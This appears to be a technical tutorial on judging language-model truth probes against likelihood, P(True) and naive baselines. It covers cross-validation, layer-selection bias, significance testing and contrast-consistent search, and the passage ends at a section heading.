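# Truth probes compared with likelihood and naive baselines: when a probe is evidence of internal knowledge

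## Truth probes, likelihood scores and naive baselines

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a statement is true from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Researchers train such probes because a model that outputs a falsehood may never have learned the fact, or may contain it internally without outputting it. An accurate probe may be detecting internal knowledge, meaning information about what is true that is present inside the model whether or not its outputs express it. But it may instead have found an easier way to guess the labels, and accuracy alone doesn't show which.

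Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers because taking a reading does not alter the network. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, asked whether a hypothetical probe score of 87.8 is high or low, which depends on what it is compared with. For truth probes, the obvious comparisons are the model's own output probabilities, predictions made from the text without any model, and a rule that ignores the statement.

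### From a sentence to a hidden state

A language model splits a statement such as "Paris is the capital of France." into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates each vector with information from the surrounding text, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. In Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open model, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. Even a short sentence produces a hidden state for every token at every layer, and whoever builds the probe has to choose which to use.

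In models that predict text from left to right, a token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that token. The state over "Paris" is the same whether the sentence goes on to mention France or Peru, so a truth probe has to take its input from near the end of the statement. To narrow down which hidden states to probe, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, copied hidden states from a prompt ending in a true statement into a near-identical prompt ending in a false one, and measured how much the model's prediction of "TRUE" or "FALSE" changed. They then used the state over the closing full stop. When they used the last word instead, the main differences between hidden states sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

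### Two linear probes

Repeat this for many statements with known labels and the result is a set of pairs $(h_i, y_i)$, where $h_i$ is a hidden state and $y_i$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The logistic-regression probe computes

$$p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $w$ holds one weight per number in the hidden state, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Training picks the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

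$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p(h_i) + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p(h_i)) \,\right]$$

a loss that punishes confident mistakes most. The probe outputs "true" when $p(h)$ is at least 0.5.

The mass-mean probe skips the optimisation. Its direction is the average hidden state of the true statements minus the average hidden state of the false ones:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad p(h) = \sigma(\theta \cdot (h - \bar{h}))$$

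with $\bar{h}$ the average over all statements. Marks and Tegmark proposed it because logistic regression looks for the boundary that best separates the classes, which need not match the direction along which the model represents truth. If hidden states also vary along some other feature that overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the interference. For test statements drawn from the same source as the training statements, they add a similar correction to the mass-mean probe and use $\theta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(h - \bar{h})$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the hidden states around their class averages. (This is linear discriminant analysis, which dates from 1936.)

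Subtracting $\bar{h}$ puts the boundary halfway between the two class averages only if true and false statements are equally common. If 70% are true, $\bar{h}$ is much nearer the true average, and the probe will tend to classify too many true statements as false unless the cut-off is also fitted.

Both probes are simple, but even a linear probe with 4,096 weights can easily overfit 100 training statements. Barring duplicates and similar coincidences, some choice of $w$ will fit any labelling of those statements perfectly, even a random one. Only accuracy on held-out statements is therefore informative.

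### Likelihood scores

A likelihood baseline uses nothing but probabilities that the model outputs. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call scores of this kind external, and scores that draw on hidden states internal. The simplest is the total log-probability of a statement $s$ with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$:

$$\log P(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

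Each term in this sum is zero or negative, so longer statements tend to score lower. Dividing by $n$ gives the per-token log-probability, which removes the direct penalty for length.

Where the data consist of questions and answers, the usual score is the log-probability of the answer $a$, with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_m$, given the question $q$:

$$\log P(a \mid q) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

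A likelihood score can be computed for the whole answer or per token, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose one answer is a single token with probability 0.4 and another is two tokens, each with probability 0.5. The first ranks higher on total probability (0.4 against 0.25), but the second ranks higher per token (0.5 against 0.4).

With two candidate answers $a$ and $b$ one can normalise over the pair:

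$$\frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a \mid q) + P(b \mid q)}$$

If a model assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.60 and "Lyon" 0.02, rescaling the two to sum to 1 gives "Paris" 0.97. This excludes the probability the model assigned to other openings, such as "The" or "It".

P(True) works differently. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False", and took the probability of the "True" option. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, also divide by the total for the two options:

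$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{P(\text{“true”} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{“true”} \mid \text{prompt}) + P(\text{“false”} \mid \text{prompt})}$$

Likelihood scores measure how expected a statement's words are, and a statement made of expected words can be false. Marks and Tegmark found that the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to statements of the form "The city of X is in Y" correlates with their truth at $r = .85$. When "not" is added to the statements, the correlation is $-.63$. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the most probable country is still France, which makes the sentence false.

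### Why every score needs a threshold

A log-probability of −14 does not show whether a statement is true. The total depends on the statement's length, and the per-token average still depends on how rare the names are. An answer's probability also depends on how many other acceptable phrasings there are, since "NYC" and "New York City" split the probability that a single phrasing would receive. When comparing two answers, 0.5 is a sensible threshold if exactly one of them is right, though the model may still give a higher probability to the more common or shorter string.

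The obvious threshold for P(True), 0.5, may be unreliable. Kadavath and colleagues found that without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated (its values did not match how often the answers were right) and typically lay close to 50%. When scores cluster there, a slight bias towards option (A) would change many labels without changing how well the scores rank answers.

So the threshold has to be set on labelled training data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this for their probability baseline in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, using training splits. Tuning the threshold on the test statements would inflate the baseline's accuracy. The best threshold on a test set always does at least as well as predicting the most common label, because it can be placed below or above every score, and on a small test set it will often do better by luck. Leaving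 the P(True) threshold at 0.5 while the probe learns its constant $b$ from the labels instead gives the probe an unfair advantage. For log-probabilities, the training data must also determine the sign, because of how "not" affects the correlation. Cross-validation rotates statements between training and testing, so the fit is repeated in every round.

### Seventy per cent accuracy

A naive baseline makes predictions without using the example, for instance by always choosing the most common label or by guessing at random. If 70 of 100 held-out statements are true, always answering "true" gets 70% right. Guessing "true" at random 70% of the time gets 58% right on average ($0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3$).

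Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on true statements and the accuracy on false ones, which takes away the reward for following the majority. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does without a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half, and 0.5 is guessing. Here there are $70 \times 30 = 2{,}100$ such pairs. Suppose a probe scores the true statement higher in 1,680 of them, for an AUROC of 0.80. The same 70% accuracy can then arise in three ways:

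| Classifier | True statements right | False statements right | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "true" | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 70% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Probe, sensible threshold | 49 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 70% | 70% | 0.80 |
| Same probe, threshold far too low | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 70% | 50% | 0.80 |

The last row shows why it helps to report both measures. A high AUROC means that the scores rank statements well, but there may still be no known usable threshold.

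### Baselines that have only the text

An input-only baseline trains on the same labels as the probe but uses only the text, or surface features such as word counts and length, without the model's hidden states. It matters because the way a dataset's false statements are produced can make them differ from the true ones in wording or length. For example, if the false statements mention obscure countries more often, a classifier trained on word counts will detect that difference without any information about geography.

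A different control tests how far a probe's accuracy comes from memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) argued that a probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn as well as on the representation. Their control task gives each word a random label, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to show that the representation encodes the property, but this is too strong an inference for truth probes. Randomising the labels also breaks their link to surface cues, so a probe that relies on obscure country names would still be highly selective. And when every held-out statement is new, no probe can predict its random label, so control accuracy is near chance and selectivity adds no information beyond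 accuracy on the real task. Belinkov also doubted that the idea carries over easily from words to whole sentences.

*Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model trained on benchmark questions, accordingly requires both a randomised-label task and the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences. For truth probes the second is the more demanding. Each of the main baselines tests a different rival explanation:

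| Baseline | Information it has | Explanation it rules out if the probe clearly beats it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commonest label or random guess | Label frequencies | Label frequency |
| Input-only classifier | Text and training labels | Surface cues of the kind that classifier can detect |
| Log-probability of statement or answer | Probabilities of the words | Plausibility of the text |
| P(True) | Probabilities of "true" and "false" after a direct question | The answer the model would give if asked |

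Evaluations should report the probe's margin over the strongest baseline, which is the probe's held-out score minus that baseline's score on the same examples, in percentage points. The comparison should use the strongest baseline because beating the weakest one is rarely difficult.

### Decodable, additional, used

Whether truth can be decoded from hidden states is the easiest thing to establish. To show that it can, the probe has to beat the naive and input-only baselines on held-out statements. A control of this kind is needed because even an untrained network passes along much of its input. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and its random layers alone cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

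Likelihood baselines help show whether a probe adds anything to the model's outputs. Haller and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on simple true and false statements, and a linear probe, a non-linear probe and P(True) each reached an AUROC of at least .96. Truth was clearly decodable, but no probe could have beaten P(True) by more than .04. When they rewrote the statements with typos or odd word order, all three scores fell and P(True) fell fastest, so probes might outperform P(True) on unfamiliar wording.

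Liu and colleagues found a large margin that did not travel. They trained a logistic-regression probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and it reached 82.3% on held-out questions from the same set. Asking the model directly whether each answer was correct gave 63.0%, so the margin was about 19 points. Averaged over eight other datasets the same probe got 54.4% and the direct question 63.3%, a margin of minus 9. Training on more than 40 datasets repaired much of this, though not everywhere: on COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, answer probability reached 88.5% and the logistic probe 75.0%, even with COPA examples in the training data. (A probe can also lose such a contest and still carry something the outputs lack, which one can test by giving a single classifier both kinds of input.)

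Neither comparison shows whether the model uses the information. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes probing as fundamentally correlational, since decodable information may play no causal role in the outputs. Testing for use requires intervening on the model. Marks and Tegmark added their probe directions to the hidden states of false statements, subtracted them from those of true ones, and measured how far the model's "TRUE" or "FALSE" prediction moved, on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is a complete switch. In LLaMA-2-13B, with probes trained on the city statements and tested on Spanish vocabulary, the mass-mean direction scored .77 for turning false into true and the logistic-regression direction scored .13, although the two classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the gap nearly disappeared (.58 against .55). A mass-mean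 direction trained only to separate likely from unlikely text, with no factual statements, scored .70 in the smaller model, so even a successful intervention needs to be compared with one that uses a likelihood direction.

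## Five-fold cross-validation on one hundred statements: a worked example

Consider an invented case. A researcher has 100 statements about 40 countries, two or three for each country, and 55 of the 100 are true. The model has 30 layers, with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. The researcher trains a logistic-regression probe and compares it with a log-probability baseline and a majority guess:

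| Method | Held-out statements right, out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Probe | 78 |
| Log-probability | 71 |
| Always the commonest label | 55 |

The probe beats the strongest baseline by 7 points. The weight this margin deserves depends on how the researcher arrived at the 78% and how much that figure would change with a different 100 statements.

With a single split into 80 training and 20 test statements, each test statement would account for 5 percentage points of accuracy. Genomics has the same shortage of samples, and *Prediction error estimation* found that estimates from a single split are seriously biased in small studies that select features from thousands of candidates, while ten-fold cross-validation is among the least biased methods. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the statements into five folds of 20, trains a classifier on four, tests it on the fifth, and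 repeats this until each fold has been the test set once. Each statement then has one out-of-fold prediction, made by a classifier that was not trained on it. The 78% is the share of those 100 predictions that are correct.

### Drawing the folds

Stratified folds all have the same mix of labels, here 11 true statements and 9 false ones. Grouped folds keep related examples, here all the statements about one country, on the same side of the split. Without grouping, "Lima is the capital of Peru" could be in the training data and "Peru's capital is Lima" in the test data, and the probe could classify the test statement correctly just by memorizing the pairing.

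This mistake happens in practice. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answers would be right, and reports that leakage between related examples inflated the results in an earlier paper and in earlier versions of the 2026 paper. Kirin had built several rows from each source item and then split the rows at random, so some training rows came from the same items as test rows. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) discloses a different kind of leak, in which about two thirds of one probe's evaluations used reasoning traces that the probe had trained on.

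Sometimes grouping makes almost no difference, but a researcher has to run the grouped version to find out. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested probes that detect errors in reasoning traces, first with ordinary stratified folds and then with all variants of each problem in the same fold. The AUROC went from 0.995 to 0.996 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.995 to 0.992 for Llama-3.2-3B, so shared problems and templates can't explain those scores.

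Grouping and stratifying can conflict, because moving a whole country to another fold also changes the label mix. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, predicted which prompts would eventually make a model fail. They kept prompts with the same intent in one fold and used the observed outcomes to assign these groups so that failures were spread more evenly. In the invented case, suppose 20 countries have two statements and 20 have three. Putting four countries of each size in each fold gives 20 statements per fold, and with some rearranging the researcher can also get close to 11 true statements in each.

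### One round of the procedure

Take the round in which fold 1 is the test set.

1. Put the 20 statements of fold 1 aside.
2. Split the other 80 into five inner folds of about 16, again by country.
3. For each of the 30 layers, and for each of four strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large weights), train a probe on four inner folds and test it on the fifth, five times over.
4. Choose the layer and strength with the best average inner score, then throw that score away.
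5. Refit the probe with those choices on all 80 statements and predict the labels of the 20.
6. Use the same 80 statements to set the sign and threshold of the log-probability baseline. If both total and per-token log-probability are candidates, let the inner folds decide between them. For the majority guess, take the commonest label among the 80.

The five rounds require 30 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 3,000 inner fits and five final ones, which take little compute for classifiers this small. Different rounds may choose different layers, so the 78% is the accuracy of the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, rather than of any single layer.

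In every fit, scaling first subtracts the mean of each of the 4,096 numbers and divides by its standard deviation. Principal component analysis (PCA) then replaces the 4,096 numbers with coordinates along the few directions in which the hidden states vary most. The means, standard deviations and directions must be computed from the training statements alone, then applied unchanged to the test statements. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) does this for scaling, with five grouped folds of 19 or 20 task groups. Kirin's number of PCA directions and regularisation strength come from cross-validation on questions outside the test set.

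Scaling on all 100 statements would probably do little damage, since it uses no labels. Steps that use labels are much riskier. Suppose the researcher used all 100 statements to pick the 20 numbers out of 4,096 that best tracked truth, and only then drew the folds. With so many candidates, some would track even random labels by chance, and they would do so in the test fold too, because its labels helped select them. Cross-validation would then show high accuracy even if none of the numbers carried information about truth.

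All methods should also use the same folds. Some folds are harder than others, but if the probe and the baseline are tested on the same statements, much of that variation cancels when their scores are subtracted. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* evaluates its classifier of failure types with five-fold cross-validation, grouped by problem and repeated six times, using the same folds for the classifier and every baseline.

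### Eighty points in 4,096 dimensions

With 80 training statements and 4,096 weights, a probe can fit any labelling, and a little algebra shows why. Write the hidden states as the rows of a matrix $H$ and the labels as a vector $t$, with $+1$ for true and $-1$ for false. A probe that gets every training statement right is any $w$ for which $Hw$ has the same signs as $t$, and it's enough to solve

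$$Hw = t$$

This is a system of 80 equations in 4,096 unknowns. If no row of $H$ is a linear combination of the others, a solution exists for every $t$, and so for all $2^{80}$ (about $10^{24}$) ways of labelling the 80 training statements.

If PCA reduces each statement to 20 numbers, a linear probe can perfectly separate fewer than one in 100,000 of the possible labellings, assuming the points have no accidental alignments. But PCA ignores the labels, so it may discard the truth direction if hidden states vary little along it. Regularisation keeps all 4,096 numbers and discourages the large weights that a probe often needs to fit arbitrary labels. It's hard to know in advance which will work better, so the inner loop can choose between them too.

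### The best of 30 layers

Now suppose the researcher skips the inner loop, runs five-fold cross-validation once for each layer, and reports the best result. If the hidden states contain nothing about truth, each layer's probe gets about 50 of the 100 statements right, with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of 30 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best layer would by itself raise the reported accuracy from about 50% to about 60%.

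Real layers are far from independent, since each builds on the one before. If the 30 layers behaved like five independent ones, choosing the best layer would inflate the probe's score by about 6 points, which is still close to the whole margin in the invented case. The log-probability baseline gets no such inflation because it has no layers to choose from.

Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, ran an experiment of this kind on brain scans of a person looking at faces and places. He inverted the labels in every other scanning session, so that no method should have predicted them better than chance, and tried almost 50 standard combinations of classifier, feature selection and smoothing. With all 12 sessions, the cross-validated scores ranged from 44% to 52%. The highest score was 57% with six sessions and 71% with four. Someone who tried all the combinations on four sessions and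 published only the best result would therefore have reported 71%.

*Clever Methods of Overfitting*, a list of ways researchers fool themselves, includes choosing parameters by their test-set performance. This is easy to do unknowingly with probes, because it is natural to plot accuracy by layer. The plot is fine, but its highest point is a biased estimate. The same caution applies to margins measured from a probe's peak score, as in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), unless the peak is located using separate data. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* also compares its two kinds of folds at the layer that did best in the same run, though an AUROC of 0.995 leaves very little room for inflation.

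### How precise is 78%?

A classifier that is right 78% of the time gets 15.6 out of 20 statements right on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20 \times 0.78 \times 0.22} \approx 1.85$ statements, or about 9 points. Fold scores of 65% and 90% in the same run are therefore nothing unusual. For all 100 statements the standard deviation is about 4 points. The Wilson interval, which behaves better than the usual "plus or minus two standard deviations" when samples are small, is

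$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.78$, $n = 100$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 69% to 85%. For the log-probability baseline, the interval runs from 61% to 79%.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because the formula treats the 100 predictions as independent. Any two of the five training sets share 60 of their 80 statements, and every statement that tests one probe helps to train the other four, so an unlucky set of 100 statements can skew all five probes in the same way.

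Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, split the variance of the average error into three parts. For $n$ statements in folds of size $m$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{n}\sigma^2 + \frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega + \frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single error (1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a right one), $\omega$ is the covariance of two errors in the same fold, and $\gamma$ is the covariance of two errors in different folds. With 100 statements in folds of 20, the weights are 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80. The binomial formula keeps only the $\sigma^2$ term. But if every pair of errors had a correlation of just 0.01, the variance would almost double, and the standard deviation would rise from 4.1 points to 5.8.

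Nobody can measure $\gamma$ from one run. If all the errors shift together, the result looks exactly like a probe with slightly higher or lower accuracy, and the spread between folds doesn't show the shift. Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no estimator of the variance is unbiased for every distribution of data. Methods that ignore the correlations can grossly underestimate the variance.

Simulations give an idea of the size of the problem. Varoquaux trained linear classifiers on artificial data for which the right accuracy was 75%, and compared the cross-validated score with the accuracy on 10,000 new samples. Together with results on real brain scans, this led to the following rough error bounds, from the 5th to the 95th percentile:

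| Examples | Typical error of the cross-validated accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | ±15 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 300 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

Coin tossing alone would give ±7 points for 100 examples. Error bars based on the spread across folds were at most 70% as wide as they should have been. *Validating the Validation* (2019) adapted the simulation to AUROC and also found the error bars too narrow, even for well-behaved artificial data with folds of equal size. Varoquaux also noticed that small published brain-imaging studies tend to report higher accuracy than large ones. Publishing only the successes would produce that pattern, but larger studies also tend to have more varied participants, which makes prediction harder.

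The closest match to a truth probe on 100 statements is a simulation in *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021). It fitted a regularised logistic regression to 90 examples with 1,000 features each, only four of which mattered. Intervals that should have missed the true error rate 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach 10%. Widening the probe's interval by that factor gives roughly 64% to 90%, which is still above the 55% accuracy of always guessing the majority label. The factor comes from the simulation rather than the probe's data, so this range is a guess at the scale of the uncertainty.

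Bates and colleagues also proved that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on other datasets from the same source better than it estimates the error of the model at hand. So if the researcher trains a final probe on all 100 statements and shares it, the 78% estimates the average accuracy of such probes but is a poor guide to whether this one is better or worse than average.

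Their remedy for the narrow intervals is nested cross-validation, a name also used for the inner loop that chooses layers. It repeats cross-validation with one fold held back and uses that fold to measure how far off the estimates tend to be. *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?* (2024) objects that the method needs over 1,000 random splits to give stable results, and that its intervals can fail on large samples with some flexible, non-parametric models. The interval failure is less of a worry for a linear probe on 100 statements. The number of splits is more of a problem, because every split would have to repeat the search over 30 layers.

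### Is a margin of seven points real?

The intervals for the probe and the log-probability baseline overlap, but that doesn't settle whether one is better, because both methods predicted the same 100 statements. It's more informative to look at where they disagree:

| | Log-probability right | Log-probability wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe right | 63 | 15 |
| Probe wrong | 8 | 14 |

The 77 statements on which both were right or both were wrong say nothing about which is better. If the two methods were equally good, each of the other 23 would be equally likely to go either way. The exact McNemar test computes how often a fair coin tossed 23 times would give a split at least as uneven as 15 to 8:

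$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{8}\binom{23}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{23} \approx 0.21$$

If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in five. With 23 disagreements, the split would have to be at least 17 to 6 for the p-value to fall below the usual cut-off of 0.05. A 95% interval for the margin runs from about −2 to 16 points.

With ten times as much data and the same proportions, the split would be 150 to 80 and $p$ about 0.000005. The margin would still be 7 points. (In reality a probe with 800 training statements would probably do better than one with 80, while a baseline that only fits a sign and a threshold would hardly change. Small samples therefore tend to understate what a probe can do.)

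How many statements would be enough? Suppose that the methods really do disagree on a share $p_d = 0.23$ of statements and that the real margin is $\delta = 0.07$. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 0.05 level, the researcher needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_d} + 0.84\sqrt{p_d - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2} \approx 370$$

statements, and slightly more for the exact version of the test. With 100 statements the chance of detecting the margin is only about 30%, and it takes a real margin of about 13 points to get to 80%. Failing to find a difference with 100 statements is therefore weak evidence that the probe adds nothing. Pairing already helps a lot: if the researcher tested the probe and the baseline on separate statements, each would need about 610.

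These figures assume that statements are independent, but statements about the same country may not be. If errors within a country had a correlation of 0.2, the 100 statements would carry about as much information as 76 independent ones. A bootstrap can account for this by drawing 40 countries at random with replacement, recomputing the margin on their statements, and repeating the process a few thousand times to see how much the margin varies. Kirin resamples questions in the same way and scores both methods on the same resamples. Class balance also matters. Kirin's test on 170 logic questions had only about 19 wrong held-out answers, and adding hidden states to the baseline raised AUROC by 0.141, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.290. On 510 new questions the gain was 0.095, with an interval from 0.038 to 0.157.

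Many researchers would compare the two methods fold by fold instead. Here are invented fold scores that add up to the same totals:

| Fold | Probe right | Log-probability right | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 17 | 15 | +10 |
| 2 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | 13 | +15 |
| 4 | 13 | 14 | −5 |
| 5 | 18 | 15 | +15 |

The differences average 7 points, with a standard deviation of 9.1. A standard t-test divides the variance by 5, as if the folds were five separate experiments, which gives a standard error of 4.1 points and $p \approx 0.16$. According to the documentation of the R package correctR, *Corrected test statistics for comparing machine learning models on correlated samples*, the standard t-test underestimates the variance and so produces too many false positives.

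The usual correction comes from Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. It replaces the factor $1/k$ for $k$ folds with

$$\frac{1}{k} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}} = \frac{1}{5} + \frac{20}{80} = 0.45$$

The standard error becomes 1.5 times as large, at 6.1 points, and $p$ rises to about 0.31. The added term comes from assuming that the correlation between folds equals the share of the data used for testing, here 20%. This assumption is a rule of thumb, and no single run can confirm it, for the reason Bengio and Grandvalet gave.

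The correction also shows why repeating cross-validation with new random folds can't replace adding more statements. Ten repeats give 50 fold scores, so the uncorrected factor would be $1/50 = 0.02$. The corrected factor is $0.02 + 0.25 = 0.27$, and it never drops below 0.25, however many repeats are run. Repeats are worth running because they average out the randomness in the fold assignment, but they reuse the same 100 statements.

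### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test answers a narrower question, which is whether the whole pipeline does better than it would if hidden states had no connection to truth. The researcher shuffles the 100 labels, reruns everything from the choice of layer to the final predictions, and records the accuracy. After $B$ shuffles, of which $b$ score at least 78%,

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B}$$

If none of 999 shuffles reaches 78%, $p$ is 0.001. Varoquaux recommends the test because it controls false positives well without a formula for the variance, but estimated from a literature search that only about 15% of studies decoding brain scans used it.

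The permutation test remains valid when a researcher reports the best of 30 layers, as long as each shuffle also picks its best layer. The researcher then compares the 78% accuracy with a null distribution centred on perhaps 56% to 60%. Choosing the layer with the real labels and shuffling only afterwards would bias the comparison in favour of the real labels. The researcher should also keep the labels for each country's statements together, moving them as a set between countries with the same number of statements.

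A small $p$ here rules out only luck. As with control tasks, a probe that relies on surface cues will also pass. The test also doesn't compare the probe with the log-probability baseline. To compare them, one can keep the labels fixed and randomly swap the two methods' predictions. Swapping statement by statement reproduces the exact McNemar test, and swapping country by country keeps each country's statements together.

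### How accuracy can fall below chance

Cross-validation sometimes gives a score well below 50%, usually for a more ordinary reason than the probe having found the truth and reversed it. For example, if 50 of 100 statements are true, a majority guess scores 0% under leave-one-out cross-validation, where each fold is a single statement. When the held-out statement is true, the other 99 include 49 true and 50 false statements, so the guess is "false". When the held-out statement is false, the majority is true, so the guess is "true" and is wrong again.

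*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) describes the general effect. Removing a statement from the training set shifts the average training label away from that statement's label, and classifiers with little signal tend to predict the average. This also lowers AUROC. In the invented case with 55 true statements, a classifier that always outputs the share of true statements in its training data would give 54/99 to every true statement and 55/99 to every false one, so its AUROC pooled over all 100 predictions would be 0.

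The effect also occurs with larger folds. If the researcher divides 50 true and 50 false statements into five folds without stratifying, a fold with 12 true statements leaves 38 true and 42 false for training. The majority guess is then "false", which is right for only 8 of the fold's 20 statements. This guess scores about 42% on average over random folds. A weak probe may be only partly affected, so it can appear to beat the naive baseline by several points when it is only guessing. Stratified folds remove most of the problem. For leave-one-out, *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* proposes rebalancing the training data, and warns that the bias can also make strong regularisation look worse than it is, which is a reason to avoid leave-one-out in the inner loop.

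In an online discussion, a researcher described shuffling the weights of LLaMA-2-13B, which should destroy whatever it knew, and then training logistic-regression truth probes on its hidden states, each made up of 5,120 numbers. The dataset had 1,500 statements about which country a city is in and 1,500 negations of them, randomly split into 80% for training and 20% for testing. Some accuracies were below 50%. Other participants asked how that was possible, since a probe with nothing to find should do no worse than always guessing the most common label.

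The researcher attributed the scores far below 50% to the split. Suppose ten statements mention India, five of them true. If the training set contains all five true ones and three false ones, a probe may learn to associate "India" with "true". The two India statements left for testing are both false. Because the full dataset is balanced, any accidental link between a word and a label in the training set comes with the opposite link in the test set. When the researcher switched to a different dataset of 10,000 inputs, the scores far below 50% disappeared.

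Negations make this worse. "The city of Mumbai is in India" and "The city of Mumbai is not in India" share almost every word but have opposite labels, so a probe that memorizes one in training will tend to misclassify the other. One participant suggested drawing the training and test sets with replacement, which removes this inverse relationship but lets some statements appear in both sets. Grouped folds avoid both problems here by keeping each statement with its negation. Every group then has one true statement and one false one, so "India" is equally common among true and false statements in both the training and test sets.

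## Contrast-consistent search against the model's own yes-or-no answers (2022)

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a truth probe on pairs of statements with opposite truth values, without labels for which statement is true. They wanted to recover what a model knows even when its output is false. A probe that only reproduced the model's answers could not do that, so they compared the probe's accuracy with the accuracy of those answers.

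### Training a probe without labels

Take the question "Are cats mammals?"

1. Write a contrast pair: the question followed by "Yes" and the same question followed by "No". Exactly one of the two is correct. For movie reviews, the two answers are "positive" and "negative".
2. Run the model on both texts and record the hidden states of the last token, $h_i^+$ for "Yes" and $h_i^-$ for "No".
3. Normalise the states. The most obvious difference between them is the word "Yes" or "No" itself, so subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state:

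$$\tilde h_i^+ = h_i^+ - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde h_i^- = h_i^- - \mu^-$$

4. Fit a linear probe $p(\tilde h) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde h + b)$. With $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$ for its outputs on the two states, minimise the sum of a consistency loss and a confidence loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \left[p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{conf}} = \min(p_i^+, p_i^-)^2$$

5. Answer "Yes" if $\tilde p_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(p_i^+ + 1 - p_i^-\right)$ is above 0.5.

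The consistency loss is lowest when the two probabilities add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the confidence loss pushes at least one of the two towards 0. If $p_i^+ = 0.9$ and $p_i^- = 0.2$, the losses are 0.01 and 0.04, which total 0.05, and $\tilde p_i$ is 0.85. Outputting 0.5 both times would give a total loss of 0.25.

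Neither loss depends on which answer is correct. A perfectly consistent probe and its opposite have the same loss. CCS therefore sorts the questions into two groups, and someone still has to determine which group gets the answer "Yes".

### Half of the gain comes from one threshold

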